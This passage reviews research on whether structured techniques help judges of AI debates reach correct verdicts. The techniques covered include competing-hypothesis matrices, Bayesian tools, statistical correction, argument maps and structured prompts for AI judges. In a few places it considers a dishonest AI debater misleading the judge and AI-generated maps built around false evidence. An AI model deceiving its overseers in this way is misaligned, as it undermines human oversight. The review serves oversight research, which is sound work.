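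The studies support Mandel and colleagues on this. The later experiments added no clear evidence that ACH reduces bias, though they don't show that it can't. Whitesmith's study could have missed a moderate benefit, and the law students had no bias towards guilt that ACH could have reduced. The most promising possibility is still that ACH helps inexperienced people, but the evidence for this comes from just twelve such people in the Iowa experiment.

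Coulthart and his critics disagree less about how people should use the evidence. His review found that weighing evidence appears to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis, and a small experiment with 21 graduate students suggested the same. These results favor keeping the matrix but dropping the rule that only contrary evidence counts.

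## Have looser structures, training or statistical correction done better?

Analysts using the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) follow fixed steps in a fixed order and add up the results by a set method. Researchers have had more success with help that leaves the order open, teaches people the arithmetic or does it for them. But accuracy has improved mostly on problems that state every probability a person needs, which a debate transcript doesn't do. The other gains are only in the quality of people's written reasoning.

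### A technique without a fixed order

*Flexible versus structured support for reasoning* (Stromer-Galley, Rossini and colleagues, 2021) compared three ways of working on a problem in a web application: reasoning without help, following a typical structured technique with steps in a set order, and using TRACE, the researchers' own technique, which supports the process of analysis without fixing its order. The TRACE users produced better reasoning than either of the other groups.

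The participants were crowd workers in the United States with at least a bachelor's degree, not intelligence analysts. Scorers assessed their work using a codebook and a key for each case. The reported benefit was better reasoning, which doesn't establish that TRACE users reached the right conclusion more often.

Stromer-Galley and colleagues suggest that agencies may do better to support flexible ways of working than to require a set sequence of steps. This fits the tribe exercise, in which most of the British analysts who used ACH ignored its scoring rule. If people are going to depart from the steps anyway, a technique that allows for this may lose less of its benefit when they do.

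But TRACE differs from ordered techniques in more than its flexibility. In *TRACE*, Xia, Østerlund and colleagues present it as a crowdsourcing platform meant to reduce bias, encourage deliberation and improve report writing. The experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from flexibility rather than the other features.

The favourable evidence on TRACE comes from its own developers, because a planned independent test was never completed. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, funded TRACE and three rival systems under a programme called CREATE, and its testers set out to compare all four with individuals using ordinary office software. Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020), who built one of the rival systems, report in *Individuals vs. BARD* that so many volunteers dropped out that the testers stopped early with no usable data.

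### Better reasoning or better answers?

In a 2009 lecture, Heuer argued that accuracy is a poor test of ACH and similar techniques, and that it is better to judge them by the quality of the analysis. An estimate depends on what the analyst could know at the time, and circumstances change. It is also hard to call a probability right or wrong, since an event with a 70% chance will fail to happen 30% of the time.

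These difficulties matter for someone assessing a single forecast. They matter less with many estimates, because researchers can check whether the analyst is well calibrated, and less still when the question already has an answer, as in most debate experiments. And if a developer trains an AI system on the verdicts, a wrong verdict rewards the wrong debater, even if the judge explained it well.

Artner and colleagues found a broader range of outcomes in intelligence products that used structured techniques. The finding is based on the reviewers' own judgment of 63 products from 2013 and 2014, 18 of which visibly used a technique. Ten of those 18 used alternative scenarios, a technique for describing several possible outcomes, so a broader range was to be expected. The result shows how much can depend on the choice of measure. None of the 18 visibly used ACH.

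The products that used a technique were also mostly about "mysteries", meaning future developments that could go several ways. None used a technique to solve a "puzzle", a factual question that enough evidence would settle. What Paul is doing in Tangier is a puzzle, so the review has little bearing on debates about questions like that. Nobody assigned the techniques at random, and analysts may have used them on the broad strategic subjects that most needed several scenarios. Artner and colleagues call the findings preliminary and propose a larger study.

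Scenarios do less well on accuracy. Artner and colleagues mention two experiments, which Philip Tetlock described in 2005, where developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. They also include a reply from Heuer and his co-author Randolph Pherson, who say that agencies use scenarios to show policymakers several possible futures and not to predict which one will happen. That is a reasonable defence, but it wouldn't help a debate judge, who has to pick an answer.

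Researchers can check whether the two measures agree by using problems with known solutions. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* describes a first step. It examines whether the official US standards for intelligence reports can measure the quality of reasoning, starting with problems that contain all the information needed to solve them. If reports that score well under the standards also tend to contain the best solutions, the scores are a useful stand-in for accuracy. Otherwise, a technique could improve the scores without improving the answers.

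### Teaching people to draw frequency trees

A standard problem about breast cancer screening shows why people might need training in probability. Suppose that 1% of the 40-year-old women who attend screening have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80% of those who have it and for 9.6% of those who don't. If a woman tests positive, how likely is she to have cancer? In a study from 1982, 95 of 100 doctors gave an answer roughly ten times too high. The problem is much easier with whole numbers of people:

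- Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of these test positive.
- The other 990 don't have cancer, but about 95 of these test positive too.
- So 103 women test positive and 8 of them have cancer, which is just under 8%.

A frequency tree diagrams this calculation by splitting the 1,000 women into those with and without cancer, then splitting each group into positive and negative tests. For *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* (2015), Mandel taught the method to 43 trainees at a Canadian military intelligence school. They solved eight problems, watched a short tutorial, then solved eight more of the same difficulty.

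In each problem, a stranger belonged to one of two equally large groups. For example, the stranger might have a trait shared by 42% of group A and 2% of group B. The probability that the stranger belongs to group A is then 42/44, or about 95%. A common mistake is to answer 42% for A and 2% for B, which add up to 44% rather than 100%. This confuses the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis with the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence.

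Before the tutorial, the trainees' two probabilities added to 0.91 on average, and afterwards to 0.99. Excluding three trainees who had mostly answered "50%" at first, the share whose answers summed to one on all eight problems rose from 54% to 83%. The share of trainees who always chose the group they had just rated more probable rose from 53% to 83%. Trainees who had done badly at first improved the most.

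These are mainly gains in coherence. A trainee who answered 60% and 40% to the example would be perfectly coherent but far from the correct 95% and 5%. Mandel's main measure of agreement with Bayes's rule would not detect this error, because it averages the two answers, so the 35-point shortfall for one group cancels the 35-point excess for the other. But he also measured the size of the errors regardless of direction, and found that the tutorial reduced them most for the more likely group, where they had been largest. So the trainees probably became more accurate too.

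The study had no control group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. Because the second test came straight after the tutorial, the study also can't show whether the improvement lasted. Earlier experiments by Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer, which Mandel cites, are more encouraging about lasting effects. After one or two hours of training with frequencies, people did as well five weeks or three months later as they had immediately after the training. People who had learned to apply the formula generally got worse over the same periods.

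A debate judge can make the same mistake as the trainees. Suppose a debater finds a quotation that fits the answer they are defending. The judge might reason that a debater with the right answer would find such a quotation 90% of the time, and so feel about 90% sure that this debater is right. A tree would prompt the judge to ask how often a debater with the wrong answer could find one too. Suppose that is 80%. Of 100 debaters, half of them with the right answer, 45 who are right and 40 who are wrong would have a fitting quotation, so the judge should be only 53% sure (45/85).

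The judge would have to guess both percentages, though. Mandel concedes that Bayes's rule is similarly of limited use to intelligence analysts, because little of their evidence comes with numbers. The tutorial might still help a judge who never writes down a number, just by getting them to ask about the second branch of the tree.

### Leaving the calculation to software

Korb and colleagues built the BARD system for the CREATE programme. Its users draw a Bayesian network and enter the probabilities, and the software calculates what those probabilities imply. Korb and colleagues compare the network to a calculator, which combines the numbers correctly whether or not they are the right numbers.

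One of their test problems involves "explaining away", which people find difficult. Suppose there is a 30% chance that it rained and an independent 20% chance that the sprinkler was on, and that either would make the lawn wet. The chance of a wet lawn is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44%. Seeing that the lawn is wet raises the probability that the sprinkler was on from 20% to 0.20/0.44, or 45%. Then learning that it rained returns the probability to 20%, because the rain accounts for the wet lawn. People tend not to lower it enough. Another test problem involves pieces of evidence that partly repeat each other, a kind of evidence that ACH users handled badly.

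Cruz, Desai and colleagues (2020), in *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving*, tested a version of BARD for individuals against a control group that used Microsoft Word and general advice on critical thinking. Korb and colleagues report that BARD users scored 0.8 standard deviations higher on a measure that combined marks for correct answers with marks for the written justification. The difference rose to 1.4 standard deviations when only the answers counted, so in this study at least, BARD improved accuracy, and the combined score understated the gain.

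Korb and colleagues then tested the full system, in which users work in small teams, see one another's networks and submit a joint report. They assigned 198 people to BARD teams and 58 to work alone with Google's office software. The teams scored higher than the individuals on all three problems, by 1.6, 2.2 and 1.4 standard deviations of the individuals' scores. The individuals had received some training in frequency methods that were, in principle, enough to solve the problems.

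These are very large effects, but the experiment compared teams using BARD with individuals working without it. Only the BARD users got a report template with reminders of what to include. Korb and colleagues think it highly unlikely that teams with Google's software would have matched BARD on these problems. The results from individual users make this plausible, but nobody ran the comparison. About half the participants in each group also dropped out over the five weeks.

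BARD succeeded, whereas a method based on Bayes's rule did not improve accuracy in the experiment by Karvetski and colleagues. Any of three differences could explain BARD's better result. BARD users had more training, their networks could represent overlapping evidence, and Korb and colleagues chose problems that were ideally suited to Bayesian networks, with all the necessary probabilities in the text.

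In both frequency trees and BARD, people judge what the evidence is worth, and a fixed calculation combines their judgments into an answer. ACH works this way too, but its calculation is a bad one. Sundri Khalsa, a Marine Corps intelligence expert, argued more broadly for combining systematic methods with intuition in a 2009 article that Artner and colleagues cite. Khalsa gathered studies from medicine, oil exploration and other fields in which such combinations improved results, though few of the studies concern intelligence techniques.

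Unaided judges seem to combine evidence poorly. In the graffiti cases, people's verdicts often contradicted their own estimates of how strong the reports were as evidence. A program could have made every verdict consistent with those estimates. This would help a debate judge whose estimates were roughly right, but not one who misread the transcript. It could also make the verdict worse if the judge's overall impression was more accurate than the separate estimates.

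### Correcting the numbers afterwards

Statistical correction lets people judge however they like and adjusts their probabilities afterwards. Mandel and colleagues tried this on answers to the tribe exercise, in which the analysts' probabilities for the four tribes usually added up to more than one.

They began with coherentisation, which replaces a person's probabilities with the closest set that obeys the rules of probability. Suppose an analyst gives the four tribes 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. These add up to 1.2, so coherentisation takes 0.05 off each, leaving 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.25. "Closest" refers to the straight-line distance between the old set and the new one, here √(4 × 0.05²) = 0.10, which also measures how incoherent the analyst was. Dividing each number by 1.2 would be simpler, and on the real data this kind of scaling worked slightly better, with an average error of 0.13 instead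 of 0.15.

Mandel and colleagues then averaged the corrected probabilities across analysts. As a benchmark, they put random numbers through the same procedure. The table gives the mean absolute error at each stage. In a large group, the random numbers average out to 25% for each tribe, so the last figure for random numbers is the error of giving every tribe 25%.

| Probabilities | Analysts | Random numbers |
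|---|---|---|
| As given | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| After coherentisation | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| After coherentisation and averaging | 0.09 | about 0.135 |

The two corrections together removed 61% of the analysts' error, but they also removed about 59% of the error in random numbers. So most of the improvement came from pulling extreme answers towards the middle rather than from pooling what the analysts knew. The combined answer of all 50 analysts was only about as accurate as copying out the tribes' population shares.

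Individual analysts had little knowledge to pool. Shuffling each analyst's four probabilities among the tribes raised the average error only from 0.13 to 0.16. But averaging did bring out the knowledge they had, because larger groups' averages ranked the tribes more accurately from most to least likely, whereas averaging random numbers did not improve their ranking. A debate judge has to put the right answer first, so ranking matters more to the judge than the size of the error.

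Most of the reduction in error came from the first few analysts. Adding a second analyst helped, as did adding a third, but no single addition after that made a significant difference. Mandel and colleagues also tried giving coherent analysts more weight, so that someone who answered 50% for every tribe counted only 8% as much as someone whose answers summed to one. The weighted average did slightly worse than a plain average.

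A debate judge gives a single confidence figure, which leaves coherentisation nothing to correct. Averaging could still help, and it resembles the voting among debate judges that added about four points to a single reader's accuracy. Some evidence from outside the laboratory also supports pooling judgments. Mandel and colleagues describe a classified prediction market in which US analysts forecast events and could see the combined forecast. Their forecasts were substantially more accurate than those the usual process produced on the same questions.

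Another correction deals with people who are too cautious. Mandel and colleagues cite earlier work in which analysts' forecasts were underconfident, and making the forecasts more extreme removed much of the problem. One way to do this is to raise the odds to a power:

corrected odds = (stated odds)ᵃ, with a greater than 1

If a is 2, the correction squares the odds, so a stated probability of 70%, with odds of 7 to 3, becomes 84%, with odds of 49 to 9. A probability of 50% stays the same and no other probability crosses it, so the correction can improve a single judge's calibration but never changes the verdict.

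Making judges' probabilities more extreme could also make them worse. It would have helped the underconfident judges in the experiments by Khan and colleagues, but the first debate group that Carro and colleagues ran ended up overconfident and would probably have needed an exponent below 1. Researchers would have to estimate the exponent from debates whose answers they already knew, with similar judges and questions.

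## Does argument mapping help people evaluate an argument?

An argument map consists of claims and the links between them, and unlike frequency trees and Bayesian networks, it doesn't need probabilities. Students who spend a semester mapping arguments improve on reasoning tests, though it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the maps. There is less evidence that mapping a particular text helps someone evaluate it, and the results are mixed.

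### Mapping a short exchange

The holiday debate that Irving and colleagues made up, in which Alice argues for Alaska and Bob for Bali, is short enough to map in full. In this map, each claim sits beneath the one it supports or attacks, and the words in italics are premises that neither debater stated:

- Conclusion: you should go to Bali.
  - Reason (Bob): Bali is warmer than Alaska, *and you should go wherever is warmer*.
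  - Objection (Alice): your passport won't arrive in time, *and you can't enter Bali without it*.
    - Rebuttal (Bob): an expedited service takes two weeks, *and you leave in more than two weeks*.

The unstated premises are the hardest part to get right. Twardy, in *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking*, recommends simple checks that Neil Thomason devised for students. One is the Rabbit Rule: "You can't conclude something about rabbits if you haven't been talking about rabbits." Every important term in a conclusion must also appear in each reason for it. Bob needs to show that the passport will arrive in time, but his claim about the expedited service doesn't include when the trip starts, so the missing premise must supply the departure date.

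The most common mistake Twardy's students made was drawing two premises of one reason as two separate reasons. For example, "Bali is warmer" and "you should go wherever is warmer" support going to Bali only together. Drawn separately, they would look like two independent arguments, and the judge might think that one would still support the conclusion if the other failed.

The finished map shows what the debate has left open. Nobody has said when the traveller leaves, so Bob's rebuttal may or may not work. A judge who can ask questions should ask about the departure date. The map also shows that Alice has given no reason to visit Alaska. But it doesn't show how much warmth should count, which the judge still has to decide.

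### Do mapping courses make people better reasoners?

Most research on mapping concerns students who practise it for months. The philosopher Tim van Gelder led the development of a well-known course and its software at the University of Melbourne. His *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (2015) pools 26 studies that tested students before and after a one-semester mapping course, and compares the result with averages from other reviews. The table gives the gains in standard deviations of the test scores.

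| What the students did | Average gain |
|---|---|
| One semester at university, with no special course | 0.11 |
| Critical-thinking courses of all kinds | 0.34 |
| Mapping courses (26 studies) | about 0.7 |
| The 15 most intensive mapping courses | 0.85 |

Maps may not explain the large gap between 0.34 and 0.85, because the most intensive courses also had a lot of homework and skilled teachers. An equally demanding course without maps might have done as well. A large randomised trial could settle this, but van Gelder says nobody had run one.

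Enthusiastic teaching doesn't seem to explain the gains. Twardy came from a rival department that had compared its students' progress with Melbourne's and found that its own students improved much less. He took over the Melbourne course partly to find out whether its success depended on van Gelder. He says he taught the first half poorly, but his students still gained 0.72 standard deviations, compared with about 0.8 under van Gelder.

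The choice of test may explain more. Both men relied on the California Critical Thinking Skills Test. Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, point out that its two versions share some identical or nearly identical questions, which could help students who take one version after the other. In recent studies that also used logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, the effects on those questions were only a third as large.

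Cullen and colleagues therefore used the LSAT and a comparison group to test their own mapping seminar at Princeton. The 105 seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly at the end of the semester than at the start, while 56 other first-year students improved by 0.5. The difference is 0.71 standard deviations. The seminar students had started slightly lower, and allowing for this reduces their advantage from 2.1 questions to 1.5. Their essays were also better than those of students in a parallel lecture course, according to a grader who didn't know who had written them.

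The study by Cullen and colleagues is the best evidence that such a course works, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the maps. The researchers couldn't assign students at random, and the comparison group had no training in analysing arguments. The seminar students spent about 100 hours over 12 weeks on classes and problem sets, and received individual feedback every week. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how much of the improvement came from visualisation.

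Less specialised programs have had smaller effects. Clearing House Unterricht (2023) summarises a 2014 meta-analysis by Wecker and Fischer of software that helps students argue and learn together, through maps or other means. Across 1,235 students, the software improved argumentation skills by 0.39 standard deviations and had no effect on knowledge of the subject.

One experiment did assign classes at random. Barstow, Fazio and colleagues (2017), in *Experimental evidence for diagramming benefits in science writing*, had some psychology students diagram the evidence for and against their hypotheses before writing a research paper. These students wrote more about whether earlier studies were relevant and valid. The diagram template had asked them to record this, so the result partly shows that they followed instructions. But some of the benefit seemed to carry over to a later paper that didn't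 require a diagram.

A course like the Princeton seminar might be worthwhile for a developer who employs the same judges for months, but someone who judges only a few debates needs the map itself to help straight away.

### Drawing a map of one article

In 2004, researchers at MITRE, which also ran the experiment on the USS Iowa, tested whether drawing a diagram of an article helped people evaluate it. Cheikes, Lehner and colleagues (2004), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Structured Argumentation Using the Toulmin Argument Formalism*, used a scheme from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, which divides an argument into six parts. Toulmin's own example is about a man named Harry:

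- Claim: Harry is a British citizen.
- Grounds: he was born in Bermuda.
- Warrant, which connects the grounds to the claim: people born in Bermuda are generally British citizens.
- Backing for the warrant: certain laws say so.
- Qualifier: presumably.
- Rebuttal: unless his parents were foreigners, or he has become an American.

A "rebuttal" here is an exception to the rule, not an opponent's reply. The scheme helps expose the warrant, which people often leave unstated. But Barstow and colleagues consider it very inefficient for realistic cases, because the user has to write out the rule behind every inference. It also doesn't help much with judging whether a warrant is good. For that reason, *Using Critical Questions to Evaluate Written and Oral Arguments* (2018) recommends adding questions that test each type of argument.

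The 22 participants in the MITRE experiment each read one of two articles, which were 1,700 to 2,000 words long. One argued that better health care in the United States could also be cheaper, and the other that the Saudi monarchy would fall within ten years. The researchers had left significant holes in both arguments. Participants rated how sound the argument was on a five-point scale, worked through a short tutorial, filled in a Toulmin template and rated the argument again.

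Drawing the diagram lowered the average rating of the health care argument by 0.6 points, as the researchers had hoped, but made no clear difference to the rating of the Saudi argument. Even the 0.6-point drop is weak evidence. It was significant on a one-sided test, but would not have been on the more usual two-sided test. There was no control group, so thinking about the article for longer might have had the same effect. And because both arguments were flawed, a procedure that made people more critical of everything would have looked like a success. The experiment should also have included a sound argument, to check that the diagram didn't lower its rating too.

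Cheikes and colleagues wrote the Saudi article to fit Toulmin's scheme, whereas the health care article was less orderly. They suggest that diagrams may help most with badly organised arguments. A debate might be badly organised in this way, because an answer to a point can come two turns later, surrounded by other material.

Diagrams of the same article varied widely. Among the ten people who mapped the Saudi article, one listed a single item as grounds and another listed 22. The article contained no rebuttals, yet nine of the ten listed at least one. Presumably some people added their own objections, which is a good way to evaluate an argument but makes the diagram a poor record of what the author said.

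Filling in the template took 44 minutes on average, after about 20 minutes of reading and more than 20 for the tutorial. In the time one trained person needed to read and map an article, three people could have read it and voted. Mapping is therefore worth the time only if it improves accuracy more than such a vote does.

### Seeing a map that someone else drew

A judge who receives a finished map avoids most of this work. In the second half of the MITRE experiment, each participant received another participant's diagram of the article they hadn't read. They spent ten minutes on the diagram, then read the article. Their ratings barely changed for the Saudi article, but they rated the health care argument 1.2 points less sound from the diagram than from the article.

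Cheikes and colleagues attribute the changes in ratings to confusion, since the people who found the diagrams hardest to understand changed their ratings the most. The diagrams may also have revealed flaws that fluent prose then concealed. Either way, people with only the diagram would have reached a different verdict from people with the full text, so it seems safer to add a map to a debate transcript than to replace the transcript with one.

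*Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics* (Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic, 2022) tested a narrower benefit. The researchers gave 98 master's students short sets of arguments and asked how strong each argument was. Some students also saw a graph with an arrow from each argument to any argument it attacked. The researchers checked the ratings against formal principles from computer science about how attacks should affect an argument's strength. The table shows how often the ratings complied.

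| Principle | Text only | Text and graph |
|---|---|---|
| Adding unrelated arguments should not change the ranking | 73% | 89% |
| An argument that nobody attacks should rank above one that somebody attacks | 47% | 73% |
| An argument that nobody attacks should get the highest rating | 39% | 57% |
| Arguments in equivalent positions in one graph should get equal ratings | 72% | 91% |
| Two sets of arguments with the same pattern of attacks should get the same ranking | 25% | 64% |

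These improvements are large, from 0.70 to 1.37 standard deviations, but they show that students followed the principles better, not that they found the truth more often. Some of the principles would help a debate judge. For example, a judge who learns to ignore irrelevant material is harder to distract. One task tested this by having students compare two reports about the colour of Lady Gaga's dress. Their ratings shouldn't have changed when they also read about her nomination for a neuroscience award.

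Other principles would be risky. If an unattacked argument always deserves the highest rating, a debater could get full marks for a false claim just because the opponent ran out of words before answering it. The principles also ignore the content of the arguments, although Vesic and colleagues recognise that people reasonably use what they already know.

The graph also failed to help with the pattern most typical of a debate, in which a rebuttal defends an argument from an objection. In the holiday debate, Bob's reply about the expedited service attacks Alice's passport objection, which attacks the recommendation to visit Bali. One formal scoring rule sets the strength of each argument at:

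strength = 1 / (1 + total strength of the arguments attacking it)

Nobody attacks Bob's reply, so its strength is 1. The objection gets 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and the recommendation gets 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3. Bob's reply makes the recommendation stronger than the objection, but not as strong as if Alice had never objected.

Petrović, Teovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Human Compliance with Normative Principles in Argumentation*, gave 1,048 people online a set of arguments in which the second countered the first and the third countered the second. Some people read that it wouldn't rain today, then that the clouds meant it would, then that clouds of that type don't produce rain. They should have rated the first argument stronger than the second, but only 10% to 17% of people, depending on the group, rated the arguments in the expected order. Seeing a graph of the arguments made no significant difference.

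It isn't clear that the participants were wrong. The first argument was a statement with no reason behind it, so a low rating seems sensible. They also took less than two minutes on average and had no tutorial, whereas Vesic and colleagues first taught their students about arguments and attacks.

*Human compliance with computational argumentation principles* (2026) reports two experiments. Graphs again helped people comply with some of the original principles but not with newly added ones, such as the principle that a rebuttal should restore the argument it defends. A short tutorial improved compliance with several principles, so one may be worth including. Drawing a graph also helped people who weren't given one, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from drawing the graph and that a judge who receives a finished map would miss that part.

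### Readers who already disagree

Maps might also help people consider an argument whose conclusion they dislike. Cullen and Sharma, in *Short Report on Initial Polarization/Argument Visualization Study*, describe an online pilot in which people read an argument for building a wall on the southern US border, either as prose or as a map with the same content. Opponents of the wall thought the argument less intelligent than supporters did when they read it as prose, but people's prior views did not predict their ratings when they read it as a map.

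The researchers suspected that the map might have worked only because it looked clever, so they also tested a jumbled version, with the same claims placed where they made no logical sense. Opponents of the wall again gave lower ratings than supporters (3.6 against 4.8), much as they had with the prose. This suggests that the real map worked because it made the argument's structure clear.

This could matter for debate judges who start with the wrong answer, because they might take the honest debater's case seriously if they saw it mapped. But Cullen and Sharma tested only one argument, and measured how intelligent it seemed rather than whether it was correct. The map also made opponents of the wall slightly more favourable to it. If mapping makes any argument more persuasive, it will help the dishonest debater too, so the judge would at least need a map that presents both sides equally.

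### Maps made by AI

A language model can now draw the map, which saves the judge the 44 minutes. *Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested such maps on 204 people in the United States. Each person answered 15 puzzles, read an AI's reasoning for an answer and could then change their own answer. The reasoning led to the right answer for ten puzzles and a wrong one for five. Some people read it as text with headings and bullet points. Others saw it as a map of short phrases, with coloured links for support and objections, and could open the full text. Both versions contained the same reasoning, so the comparison tested only the format.

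On hard verbal puzzles, such as working out the order of seven objects from a list of clues, people with the map accepted a wrong answer from the AI 20 percentage points less often. They also rejected the AI's wrong answer and chose the right one 18 points more often. On easy verbal puzzles, the map made no clear difference.

The overall benefit was smaller than these figures suggest, because the AI was right about six of the ten hard puzzles. On hard verbal puzzles, people's accuracy in accepting or rejecting the AI's answer rose by about 6 percentage points, which chance could explain (p = .064). The figures imply that people with the map also rejected right answers about 4 points more often. The map therefore seems to have made them better at spotting errors, but also a little more suspicious in general. Both effects were stronger in people who enjoy demanding thinking.

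The map made people worse at judging the AI's answers to visual puzzles, which required finding the rule behind a pattern of shapes. People with the map correctly accepted or rejected the AI's answer 17 percentage points less often than those with text. Wang and colleagues think this happened because the map gave people abstract statements about the shapes when they needed to look at the shapes themselves.

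People solving the verbal puzzles could check each step in the map against the clues, but a judge in a debate about a hidden story can't do this, because they can't see the story. For example, no map of the Tangier debate could have shown the judge who spoke the line about tourists. The experiment therefore gives more reason to try maps in debates where the judge can see all the evidence. Even those debates differ from the experiment, in which people read one AI's case for one answer, a setup closer to consultancy than to debate.

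Participants also preferred the format that helped them less. They found the map more tiring and less satisfying than text for verbal puzzles, but more engaging and helpful for visual puzzles. A developer who relied on judges' preferences to choose a format could easily pick the less useful one.

### Who should draw the map?

AI-made maps now appear to record texts accurately. In *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026), two people rated such maps at 2.96 out of 3 for including all the main claims and 2.92 for adding nothing that the text didn't support. Wang and colleagues found structural faults in only 5 of their 180 maps. This is a big improvement on the MITRE participants, whose counts of the grounds in one article ranged from 1 to 22.

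But an accurate map can represent a bad argument. When Wang and colleagues had the AI argue for wrong answers, half of the 60 resulting maps contained a false conclusion drawn from true evidence, and 43% contained false evidence. The maps for right answers had almost no such errors, so a careful reader could use the errors to detect a wrong answer, but the reader would have to do the checking.

A map can also mislead by omitting an unstated premise. If the map of the holiday debate left out the premise that the traveller leaves in more than two weeks, Bob's reply would look like a complete answer to Alice. People rating the map would still find that it included every claim in the text and added nothing. To notice the gap, the judge would have to ask what Bob's reply assumes, which is much of the work a ready-made map was supposed to save.

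## Do AI judges decide better when given a structure?

Much debate research uses AI models as judges, and it is easy to make them follow a procedure. A model can fill in a long matrix in seconds, and a program can do the arithmetic. So far the gains in accuracy have mostly been small, and some structures have made the judge worse. Several of the better results also measure something other than whether the judge found the truth.

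### Giving models a library of techniques

Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Action*, gave 15 models a library of 12 structured techniques, including the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). Their benchmark, HypoArena, has 988 cases based on documents such as research papers, accident reports and accounts of server failures. The researchers removed the conclusions from each document and asked the models to propose hypotheses worth investigating. Each model did this once directly and once after choosing and working through some of the techniques.

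Another AI model compared the answers in pairs, and the researchers turned its verdicts into ratings similar to chess ratings. The techniques raised the ratings of nine models and lowered those of six, with an average change of about zero. Models' initial ratings had almost no relationship to their gains (a correlation of −0.10 across all 15), even though Kimi K2.5, the weakest model, gained 88 points and Claude Opus 4.6, the second strongest, lost 58.

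The average combines opposite results from two kinds of case. In the scientific cases, which required a single hypothesis, the techniques lowered the ratings of 12 of the 15 models, with an average change of −25 points. In the cases about finance, server failures and accidents, which allowed several hypotheses, 11 of the 15 models improved, with an average change of +25 points. Zhong and colleagues noticed that models using the techniques sometimes developed several good ideas but left most of them out of the final answer. That can't explain the pattern, because leaving out good ideas should lower ratings most in the cases that allowed several hypotheses.

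A debate judge also has to give a single answer, so the result for the scientific cases is a little discouraging. But the models had to come up with hypotheses, whereas a debate judge only has to choose between two. The models also picked their own techniques, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of ACH.

### A formula for the strength of an argument

Other researchers impose structure with an argument graph, which is an argument map in a form that a program can score. One scoring rule, called QuAD (short for Quantitative Argumentation Debate), gives every argument a starting strength between 0 and 1 and then adjusts it:

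- If an argument has only attackers, multiply its starting strength by (1 − attacker's strength) for each attacker.
- If it has only supporters, multiply its distance from 1 by (1 − supporter's strength) for each supporter.
- If it has both, do both calculations and take the average.

Suppose every argument in a debate about random breath tests for drivers starts with a strength of 0.5. One side claims that the tests save lives, and the other replies that they won't deter habitual drunk drivers. The reply lowers the claim's strength to 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. If another argument of strength 0.5 then attacks the reply, the reply falls to 0.25 and the claim recovers to 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375.

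QuAD's arithmetic ignores the content of the arguments. In the actual debate, the claim cites a finding that there were 20% fewer alcohol-related crashes in states with sobriety checkpoints. The reply doesn't dispute that figure, but it still halves the claim's strength. Because nobody attacks the reply, QuAD ranks it above the claim, though many careful readers would rank the claim higher.

### Ranking arguments from the text alone

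*Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could reproduce QuAD's rankings without seeing the graph. It used 19 short debates from pro-and-con websites and the three acts of the play *Twelve Angry Men*. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B read the arguments in order and ranked them from strongest to weakest.

| Prompt | Correlation with QuAD, website debates |
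|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 0.11 |
| Three examples with the correct ranking | 0.29 |
| Instruction to reason step by step and list attacks and supports | 0.32 |
| Three worked examples that list attacks and supports | 0.46 |

Listing the links and seeing examples each helped, and doing both helped most. On the play, switching from a plain instruction to worked examples raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.35. The models also became better at identifying which argument attacked or supported which.

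This shows that prompts can get a model to follow a rule more closely, but agreement with QuAD is not the same as accuracy. The plain instruction didn't explain the formula, so a model would have scored lower for ranking the crash statistic above the reply, even though that is a sensible judgment. Some of the improvement probably came from the model learning what the researchers meant by a strong argument.

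The models' performance also depended on the order of the arguments. When Sanayei and colleagues shuffled them without changing the links, Llama 3's correlation under the best prompt fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on the website debates and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play. The models also did worse on long debates. All four models are now old, and larger versions of Llama did better than smaller ones, so current models would probably score higher.

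### Letting a program compute the verdict

A developer can also take the final decision away from the model. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, describe a system that checks a claim in three steps:

1. A language model writes one argument for the claim and one against it. In a larger version, it also writes an argument for and against each of those.
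2. The model scores each argument from 0 to 1.
3. A program combines the scores with a variant of QuAD and calls the claim true if its final strength is above 0.5.

In one example, the claim is that Spain once banned Kepler's works. The model scored its supporting argument 0.85 and its attacking argument 0.70. When support is stronger than attack, the formula is:

final strength = start + (1 − start) × (support − attack)

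If the claim had started at a neutral 0.5, it would have reached 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.575. The published figure is 0.75, which implies that the model started the claim at about 0.71 and that the two arguments raised it by only about 0.04.

The accuracy results are consistent with this. The table averages them over seven fairly small models and three sets of claims, on general knowledge, reasoning and medicine.

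| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ask whether the claim is true | 66% |
| Ask for a confidence score, with no arguments | 66% |
| Ask for step-by-step reasoning first | 68% |
| Argument graph, neutral start | 60–62% |
| Argument graph, starting from the model's own score for the claim | 65–66% |

Freedman and colleagues call their system comparable with ordinary prompting, which is reasonable only when the claim starts at the model's own score. The graph added almost nothing to that score, and the system was clearly worse without that score as a starting point.

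The graph does give a verdict that people can inspect and correct. In another example, the system wrongly rejected a claim because the model had given a fallacious counterargument a score of 0.9. Lowering that score to 0.5 reversed the verdict. The formula guarantees that weakening an argument against a claim never makes the claim weaker, whereas nobody can be sure how a model will respond to the same objection made in a prompt. This could help a human supervisor, provided the supervisor can tell which argument is fallacious.

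### Computed verdicts on real debates

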